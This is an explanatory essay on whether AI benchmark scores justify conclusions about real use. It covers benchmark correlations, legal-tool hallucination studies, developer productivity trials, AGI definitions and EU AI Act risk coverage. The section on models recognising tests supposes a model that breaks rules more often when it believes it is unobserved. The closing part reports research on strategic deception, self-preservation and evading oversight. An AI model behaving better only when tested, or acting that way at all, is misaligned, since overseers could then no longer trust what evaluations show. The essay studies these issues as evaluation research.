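Time partly explains why scores on different tests correlate. If researchers compare models from 2023 with models from 2026, almost any two tests will rank them similarly, even if scores on those tests are unrelated among models released in the same month. Newer models have better training data and methods, and often more computing power. Size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) studied an earlier leaderboard on which the general factor followed model size. Removing the part of each score that size predicted lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, as Zhu recounts. Neither adjustment eliminated the general factor, so size and time probably don't fully explain it.

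Epoch AI suggests that developers may also be improving each release in many fields separately, for example by buying training data for each one. Scores would then rise together because companies invest in many fields at once. This would be a problem for buyers, because a field that no developer invests in could stay behind while the index rises.

Tests can also agree because they share a format, which mattered more than a shared label in Desai and colleagues' data. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, the tasks with the highest loadings on "language modelling" include three that measure how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Those three may load on the same factor because they test the same ability, or only because they share a format. All of Zhu's benchmarks ran on one company's harness, so a model that handles that harness badly could score lower on many of them at once.

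Finally, the models may have a general ability that helps with many kinds of work. Epoch AI compares this ability to IQ and speculates that it could depend on the length of text a model can reason about coherently. There is some evidence for such an ability. AI systems have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rare programming languages as in common ones. But tuning models for one programming benchmark usually lowered their scores on another, so training does not always build a general ability.

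These four explanations are compatible, and the correlations alone cannot show how much each contributes, because each would make scores rise together. To separate them, researchers could train copies of one model on a single domain and test them on others. Gains in the untrained domains would point to a common ability, while almost no gains would point to separate investment. Researchers could also test law and medicine in both multiple-choice and essay form. If the two multiple-choice tests agreed more closely than the two law tests did, format would be the more likely cause. They could remove the effect of time by comparing models of similar size released within a few weeks of each other, but they would need many such models.

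Developers are best placed to run the training experiments, since they can change one thing and keep everything else the same. A public leaderboard contains only finished models, which differ in data, size, methods and date.

### Domains that nobody has tested

Even if a common ability were proven, a buyer could not use a model's overall score to predict how well it does in an untested domain. Epoch AI's formula uses a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, both estimated from models' scores on that benchmark. Neither number is available for a test of court clerks' work that no model has taken, so a model with an overall score of 174 could have an expected score of 95% or 5% on that test.

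Once some models have been scored on the new test, researchers can estimate its difficulty and predict the other models' scores, but only if they first check that the new scores follow the general factor. The existing correlations come from benchmarks that test-makers chose to build, mostly in fields with clear instructions and easily checked results. Researchers cannot infer from them whether scores for comforting a grieving customer would follow the same pattern.

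Refusal and over-refusal tests are an exception among existing tests. In Desai and colleagues' data, models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, so a higher general score could not indicate better results on both.

Correlation also measures how similarly two tests rank models, not how well the models do the work. Two tests can rank ten models identically while the best model scores 90% on one and 5% on the other. No one could have predicted from rankings alone that the leading models of February 2026 would score 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's index also failed to meet the organisation's own standard for an employee. The index correctly ranked them above older models, but Epoch AI had to give them the work to find out whether they were good enough.

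## From test scores to results in use

A company that buys AI usually cares about something several steps beyond a benchmark score, such as whether its clients get better advice. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates four stages that people often run together. For a law firm, they might look like this:

| Stage | What someone could measure | What is new at this stage |
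|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Correct answers to set questions | The starting point |
| Product | Defects in drafts written for real requests | A legal database, a search tool, the firm's instructions and its own mix of cases |
| After review | Defects left in the final memo | The lawyers' skill, time and attention |
| Consequences | Errors that reach clients, hours saved | The number of memos, the cost of an error and the firm's use of the spare time |

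The results can get better or worse at each stage even if the model stays the same. A good search tool can make up for gaps in the model's knowledge, and a tired lawyer can miss mistakes that an alert one would catch.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucination

Some sellers of legal research software made promises about their products without testing them. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters claimed that its tools avoided hallucinations. Both companies' products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a trusted database and gives the model the passages it finds.

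In *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested these products. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Reynolds cites the 2025 journal version, which reports that both companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries and that Thomson Reuters' gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

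The companies had inferred from the reliability of one component, the database, that the whole product's answers would be reliable. But a model can misstate a real case, and a search can miss the most important one. The tests are now more than two years old, so their percentages are poor estimates for current products, but a buyer would still need a test of the complete product.

### Goodman's riddle

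Reynolds traces the difficulty to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. This supports the claim that all emeralds are green. Now define an emerald as "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits the claim that all emeralds are grue equally well. The two claims disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

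A test result can fit several plausible descriptions of what a model does well. A model that answers most questions in a legal benchmark may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions when someone supplies the relevant text, or at recognising patterns from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the same score, but they lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo on current law and the model has to find the cases itself.

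To tell the three descriptions apart, a tester has to change the condition that might matter, for example by removing the supplied text. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help, because all three descriptions predict success on those too.

### Two sound studies and an unsound conclusion

Even if evidence supports each step from score to use, the steps may not add up. Reynolds writes this principle as

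Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference that makes C₁ first and then C₂, and Warr means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its intended use. Good evidence for each inference does not guarantee good evidence for the combination.

A benchmark and a study of human review can both be accurate and still leave a serious failure unmeasured. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the text is supplied, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product with a search tool. Suppose also that the search misses a controlling case, one that courts must follow, on 20% of requests, and that the lawyers don't notice because they are looking only for invented citations. A fifth of the final memos would then be seriously defective, even though both findings are true, because the benchmark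 did not test searching and the review study did not measure missing cases.

The combination can also fail when the studies do meet. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and another finds that lawyers catch 90% of the defective drafts from the same systems. To combine them, a tester needs

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

where B is the benchmark score, D is the state of the draft, Z is the state of the final memo, and the sum covers every possible state of the draft. The first term depends on B as well as D, so the tester needs to know how well review works for systems with that particular score. The second study gives only an average over all the systems.

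The average can mislead if better systems make mistakes that are harder to see. In this invented example, the stronger system leaves out cases, while the weaker one invents citations that any lawyer would notice:

| Per 100 drafts | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defects left if review catches 90% | 1 | 4 |
| Defects actually left | 5 | 0 |

Lawyers caught 45 of the 50 defects, so the 90% figure is correct. But the system with the better benchmark score and drafts produces worse final memos.

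### Checking where the studies join

Reynolds proposes an audit that compares the end of one study with the start of the next in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If one study tests a bare model and the next tests a model with a search tool, the object has changed, and someone must supply evidence to connect them. If all five match, the auditor still has to check that the studies' assumptions are compatible and that the combined conclusion allows for the uncertainty in both studies and any data they share.

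Reynolds illustrates this with a hypothetical group of employment lawyers in Ontario who want an AI system to draft research memos. The group tests the system on 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. The system also writes a second draft of every memo after the testers put similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results.

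The group will accept a use only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos have a substantive defect, and if no final memo has a citation that leads nowhere. The invented results are:

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
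| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

Two defective memos in 200 is 1%, but with so few memos the true rate could be as high as 3.11%, just over the limit. The group could find out whether the rate is within the limit by testing more requests with irrelevant cases added. It could not rely on the good result on ordinary searches, or assume that success with termination clauses carries over to notice periods because both are employment law.

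These verdicts do not depend on the developer's benchmark score. Reynolds calls this replacement, because direct evidence from the firm's own work takes the place of the inference from the benchmark. That evidence does not confirm the inference. To find out whether benchmark scores predict defects, the lawyers would have to test several systems with different scores on the same requests.

### Does this add anything to Kane?

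Critics could object that Reynolds has only restated an existing theory. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, argued in 2013 that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. In his view, testers should state and support every inference and assumption between the score and its use. An argument that met this standard would already include the assumptions that connect one study to the next.

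Reynolds accepts this and does not claim to have found a gap in Kane's theory. Reynolds replies that Kane's remark that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link assumes that the links form a chain. With AI, a developer may test the model, a software company may test the product and a customer may study its own staff. Someone later combines these results into one argument, so it is worth asking first whether they connect.

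The reply successfully defends the audit but concedes that it is a procedure for applying Kane's theory to scattered evidence, not a new theory of validity. The audit's practical value is still uncertain because Reynolds' legal results are invented. The paper proposes that researchers compare evaluators' decisions with and without the audit. An evaluator could also rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passed, so Reynolds wants evaluators to write down the claim before they see the results.

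### When maintainers read the code

Software offers some of the best evidence about these stages, because programmers keep detailed records of their work. METR (2026) studied the step from automatic testing to human review. Four maintainers from three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks when it scored the models. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not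 fix the fault.

The agents had only one attempt and, unlike most human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result may not hold for current systems. The study does show that code could pass the tests and still not be worth merging.

How much this gap matters in practice depends on whether it closes. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that a "messiness tax" may reduce the length of task models can handle in real work by a constant factor. If that factor were four and the length doubled every seven months, real-world ability would trail the benchmarks by two doublings, or 14 months. METR found weak signs that the gap is widening, since the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. That difference was no longer statistically significant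 when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

### Trials with software developers

Good AI-written code may still save no time if people have to explain the task, wait and check the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured the time directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

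The researchers defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The best models at the time could already fix 40% to 52% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so their scores gave no reason to expect a slowdown.

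In an earlier laboratory experiment, AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a basic web server. But that task required no knowledge of an existing project, whereas the projects in the trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to other settings or later models.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both 95% intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done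 without AI.

This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for 40% of a developer's work and makes no difference to the rest, saving 20% of the total time. If the developer submits only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no effect. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people drop out. It could not measure time reliably when developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

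In a pilot published on November 30, 2026, METR avoided the problem by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures how much better one model is than the other for this task, but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

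### Faster work and more valuable work

Asking people about their productivity is cheaper than running a trial, but the answers depend on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Both can be true because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard adds little to the project.

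The first trial gives reason to doubt even the lower figures, since its participants misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable by more than one measure. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

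A similar error arises when economists estimate gains in output from the time AI saves on individual tasks. METR (2026) examines an estimate in which using Claude cuts task time by 80%. Because the affected tasks have a weight of only about 0.11 in the total, the implied gain in output is around 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high. People bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the savings on those tasks do not represent all the work in the same category.

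### From more code to more software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used company records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the number of work items the firms completed did not rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed items.

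Code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed changes. A benchmark that measures only how well an agent writes code would not measure this, because reviewers do the extra work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. With all three generations of AI tools, including autonomous agents, developers saved 180% more changes to their code. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. App marketplaces had somewhat more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

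Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. Under a standard production formula, if AI and human effort start out equally important and human effort stays the same, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. This limit would change if AI took over the reviewing as well, or if firms reorganised the work.

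Hong and colleagues offer another explanation for why economic effects lag behind scores. Test-makers often design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones, not with people, and choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers may also train toward the tests. Above all, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in partly correct work. An employer can hand over a task only when the output is reliably good enough, so a rise in score from 20% to 65% could have little economic effect, while the smaller rise from 65% to 100% could have a large one. They expect much larger effects as AI becomes that reliable on more tasks.

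If the threshold is the main obstacle, better models should remove it task by task. If human bottlenecks matter more, firms could have excellent models and still wait for reviewers, customers or regulators. The software studies support the bottleneck explanation most directly, but poor code also slows reviews, so better models would probably ease both problems.

### When a model recognises a test

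All of these inferences depend on a model behaving in use roughly as it did in the test. It may not do so if it can tell when it is being tested. Tests often have features that could give them away, such as unusually tidy instructions, fictional company names or an obvious opportunity to misbehave. Training may also have taught the model to behave especially well in situations with these features.

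In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at it. The experiment does not show that models act on what they recognise, because the researchers asked them directly and did not measure their behaviour afterwards.

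If they do act on it, the error can be large. For example, a model might break a company's rules 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the test items, testers will observe a rate of 2.8%, while the company will see 10%. More items of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the wrong number. Keeping the items private would not help either, since a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen.

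Whether a model recognises that it is being tested probably matters less for a test of skill, such as finding a clause in a contract, than for a test of conduct, such as whether an agent hides a mistake. A model that cannot find the clause won't find it just because it recognises the test. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, and companies can keep checking a system's work after they start using it.

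### Shops, cafés and open-ended trials

Another response is to make the test as realistic as possible. In Vending-Bench, the vending-machine business, each decision is easy, but the agent has to keep making sensible ones for a long time. Because the business is simulated, testers can restart it from the same position. In the original 2025 study, Backlund and Petersson found that every model went badly wrong in some runs, for example by misreading a delivery schedule, and that models rarely recovered. A tester who saw only one successful run would have missed these failures.

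The AI-run Andon Café has real customers and costs, and the agent's mistakes have consequences outside the test. But nobody can rerun the same month with a different model, so if the café makes money, the reason could be the agent's decisions, a good location or warm weather.

A fair comparison would need many cafés. Suppose that yearly profits at otherwise similar cafés have a standard deviation of $20,000, and that one model would earn $10,000 more than another on average. Testers would need about 63 cafés per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would also take a year, by which time both models would be out of date.

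CRUX, a collaboration of researchers, evaluates AI in real settings where nobody can define success precisely or grade it automatically. According to Epoch AI, it also collects earlier one-off experiments, such as Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own job. Researchers can use such trials to discover problems that no one thought to put in a rubric and to see why an agent failed, which they can't learn from a percentage score. However, teams may give agents different amounts of help or judge success differently, so their results are hard to compare.

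Epoch AI expects more tests like the café, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of traditional benchmarks. Repetition would help most if the teams fixed conditions such as the starting budget, the tools and the rules for human intervention. This would make the tests somewhat less realistic, since real owners change their plans when something goes wrong. A single café is enough to show that an agent can run one, and it may uncover failures that a simulation would never produce, but it is a poor way to choose between two agents.

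### Economic growth as the benchmark

In a 2025 interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed judging AI by whether the world economy grows at 10% a year. One advantage of this benchmark is that developers cannot train a model on next year's economic output. Another is that growth reflects every stage from the model to its users, so a system that scores well on exams but helps nobody would add little to it.

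It is hard to tell how much economic growth AI caused. If the world economy grew by 4% instead of 3%, the extra point could come from AI, cheaper energy or recovery from a recession. Building data centres also adds to measured output before anyone has done useful work with them. Chen and Stratton could estimate the effect of coding agents by comparing firms that adopted them at different times, but there is no world economy without AI to compare with ours. Even their method estimates the effect of agents as a group, not of one company's model.

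Growth figures also arrive too late for most decisions. Firms need time to reorganise their work before the benefits appear, and statistical agencies publish their first estimates weeks after a quarter ends and may revise them for years. Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead in Epoch AI's October 2026 test of its own work, and its successor was out by mid-November. A hospital that waited for growth figures before choosing a model would learn about systems it could no longer buy, and it still would not know whether any of them wrote safe discharge notes. It could find that out in a few weeks by checking a sample of its own notes.

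## What would count as enough coverage

A hospital deciding whether to trust a system with its discharge notes has to answer only one narrow question. Broader claims need more evidence, and some need a different kind.

The easiest claim to support is that a system can do a certain kind of work at all. One valid proof of an open conjecture shows that a system can do original mathematics. A handful of sound merger memos shows that it can write them, though not how often it will fail. The claim that a system is generally intelligent covers many abilities, so testers have to decide which ones count and test them all. The hardest claim to support is that a system cannot do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. One successful attempt would refute this claim, but testers can't prove it through failed attempts, however many they make, because it covers every prompt,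 tool and plan that anyone might try, including those no tester thought of.

The same result can therefore be enough evidence for one claim but not for another. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They consider this reasonable evidence that the system can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, though even that inference is open to dispute, since Olympiad problems require only school mathematics. The result is much weaker evidence that the system has reached expert human reasoning, which also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

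Testing a broad claim requires a list of what the tests should cover. Test-makers have based such lists on human work, theories of the mind and the harms that worry regulators. Salaudeen and colleagues instead propose working out the required coverage for each claim.

### What a perfect score rules out

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures that the test happened to miss. If a system fails a fraction f of all tasks of some kind, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

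f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Tasks passed without a failure | Failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Below about 45% |
| 220 | Below about 1.4% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 300,000 | Below 0.001% |

If a model did acceptable work on all 220 public GDPval tasks, its overall failure rate would probably be below 1.4%. But with only five tasks per occupation, its failure rate in nursing could be as high as 45%. A model that failed 40% of nursing tasks and none in the other occupations would have an overall failure rate of only 0.9% and about an 8% chance of passing all five nursing tasks. Even if a model passed every task, OpenAI would need 299 tasks per occupation, or 13,156 in total, to show with the same confidence that its failure rate was below 1% in each of the 44 occupations.

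These limits also assume that testers draw tasks at random from the work in question. OpenAI did not choose GDPval's tasks this way, so a perfect score would set no limit on failures in the kinds of work GDPval leaves out.

### A sample of human work

Human work is a sensible basis for a list of what to test, because labour departments have already made such lists and employers know what acceptable work looks like. A sample of real tasks also includes whatever mix of abilities a job requires, so testers don't need a theory of intelligence.

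A random sample of work is hard to get. Testers could pick workers and hours at random and turn whatever each person was doing into a task, but much of the material would be confidential, and many of the hours would capture only part of a conversation. Random samples also tend to miss rare events. If a pilot spends one hour in 10,000 on an emergency, a sample of 220 hours has about a 98% chance of including no emergency. Testers can add emergencies on purpose, but then they have to decide how much each one counts.

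Existing tests cover only a small part of O\*NET's list of tasks. Better tests could close that gap, but even tests that covered every job in the economy would miss things that nobody does for a living, including some of the most dangerous uses of AI. For example, an AI system might write a different fraudulent message to each of a million people overnight.

### A list of mental faculties

If a few abilities underlie all mental work, testing those abilities would also give some evidence about performance in jobs that nobody has listed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match or exceed the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental skills. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben also uses, and gives each one 10% of the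 score. It excludes physical skills such as movement and touch.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
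| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as the gist of a story or a user's corrections. Most exams would miss this weakness. Much stronger models have come out since, but the paper's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still earns nine points for speed, although a system that retains nothing between sessions is hard to call generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

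Different weights would not solve the problem. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If testers multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, and the total would no longer show the progress between them.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the AI system and a large group of people the same held-out tasks, instructions and tools. The group would represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. The result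 would be a profile showing what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, rather than a total score.

Few people are above the median on all ten faculties, so a system that beat the median person on every one would have fewer weak spots than most people. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be about one in 11.

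The framework is still largely a plan. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework in March, when DeepMind also launched a public contest to build new tests.

The two groups disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard using a search engine to make up for poor recall as a workaround that hides a weakness. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit that a memory test with internet access would only measure search. A buyer has little reason to care whether a system remembered a date or looked it up, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to know how the system would handle months of private work that no search engine can find.

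Neither group claims that its scores would show whether a system can do a job. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation. Burnell and colleagues write that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work, and that companies must test a system on their own workflows before using it.

### Whether a benchmark of general intelligence can exist

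*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that no finite set of tasks can represent general ability, and that argument applies to these lists too. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* adds that claims of generality are hard to disprove conclusively, so the dispute can continue whatever the scores are.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid the problem by describing tasks without fixing a set of questions. Examiners can use the best tests available at the time, and a system that masters the published examples has not necessarily mastered the task. This makes the definition much less vulnerable to contamination and saturation. But Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that two examiners may give the same system different scores. Without fixed questions, the definition is no longer a benchmark in the usual sense, and it is much less useful than one for comparing systems.

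A fixed benchmark can still refute a claim that a system is as general as a person. For example, a system that cannot learn from experience lacks part of the normal human range, and a sound test of learning could reveal that. Good scores on all ten faculties would support the claim without proving it, because the list might be incomplete. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their list, and they point out that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser sensors.

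A benchmark of general intelligence is therefore possible if its makers name the people they are comparing systems with and treat a high score as evidence that may later turn out to be incomplete. Even the top score on any benchmark could not prove that a system is generally intelligent.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Testers could cover only some tasks if they could predict how a system would do on the rest. Epoch AI's index needs models' scores on a test to estimate the test's difficulty, but *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) estimates difficulty from the task itself.

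Researchers wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a task can make, such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and understanding other people's minds. Each rubric has a scale from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, then ran 15 models on the items to estimate each one's abilities on the same scales.

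Suppose a model's abilities on four of the scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME problems, is no help in predicting whether a model will solve a particular problem.

Two of the scales rate features that make a score misleading. One rates how unusual an item is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. The other rates how much work it takes. Ten simple additions require no more skill than one, but a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will get all ten right about 60% of the time.

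Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict success on individual items from the ratings. It predicted better than programs that worked from the items' text, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen. A court could rate its clerks' tasks this way and forecast an AI system's success on them before anyone built a benchmark.

However, the unseen tasks in the study still came from benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues do not address interactive work, such as a job in which the client changes the request halfway through. The forecast would also miss any demand that is not on the scales, such as keeping a secret for several weeks, and it becomes a guess when a task demands more than anything in the test. A court that checks its clerks' work could tolerate an occasional wrong forecast, but someone who wants to rule out help with a weapon could not, because a single wrong forecast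 might mean that the system gives that help.

### A list of risks

Regulators start from possible harms. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their effects could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks, as Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. A voluntary Code of Practice names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that benchmarks can also affect which models fall under these rules, because Article 51 refers to them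 as an indicator of systemic risk.

The best argument for such a list is that it makes developers test for things no customer would pay to check. The list's weakness is that it names risks without specifying how to test for them. Emmerson and colleagues note that the Act does not state which technical evaluations would provide good evidence. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require "appropriate" levels of accuracy but set no method for measuring it.

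*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well popular benchmarks covered the Code's concerns. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash to match 194,955 questions to 13 capabilities and nine tendencies in the Code. Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, and the model agreed with them fairly well (0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Subject | Matching questions |
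|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | Over 100,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The last three capabilities are central to loss of control. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) repeats the zeros as a finding about the "entire public benchmark corpus", but Prandi and colleagues studied only six benchmarks. Two of these, MMLU and the bias test BBQ, supplied 89% of the questions. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, about seven times the number in the original test, probably because their count includes practice material distributed with the test.

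The choice of benchmarks also contributed to the gaps. Prandi and colleagues left out programming tests, the most likely place for tasks related to AI research. They also left out SecureBio, a test of biological risks that they list among those OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their study is good evidence that familiar public benchmarks were a poor basis for a safety claim in 2025, but it does not show that nobody was testing for loss of control. They acknowledge that developers also commission confidential evaluations.

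High counts can also mislead. By the study's measure, 88.2% of the questions are relevant to harmful manipulation. Most of them qualify because a wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination, which the study treats as part of manipulation. A model could answer all of these questions correctly and still be very good at deceiving voters.

Emmerson and colleagues have since built a public index that covers all four risks, with 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. They reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated work situation. Scoring each item by a model's worst response instead of its average lowered the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Some of this drop may come from the rewriting, since a reviewer judged that only 83% of a sample of changed items still tested the original harm. If the items were split evenly, each risk would have about 300, so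 even a perfect record would only show that a model fails on less than about 1% of similar requests. Many users may not notice such limits, since only ten of the 21 people who tried the index reported understanding what a score did not represent, although 20 reported understanding what it did.

Experiments outside the usual benchmarks have produced more evidence on loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it named, covered all of that property and would generalise to real use. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. This label describes the direction and quality of the evidence, not the probability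 of the risk. The two available studies on autonomous replication gave conflicting evidence.

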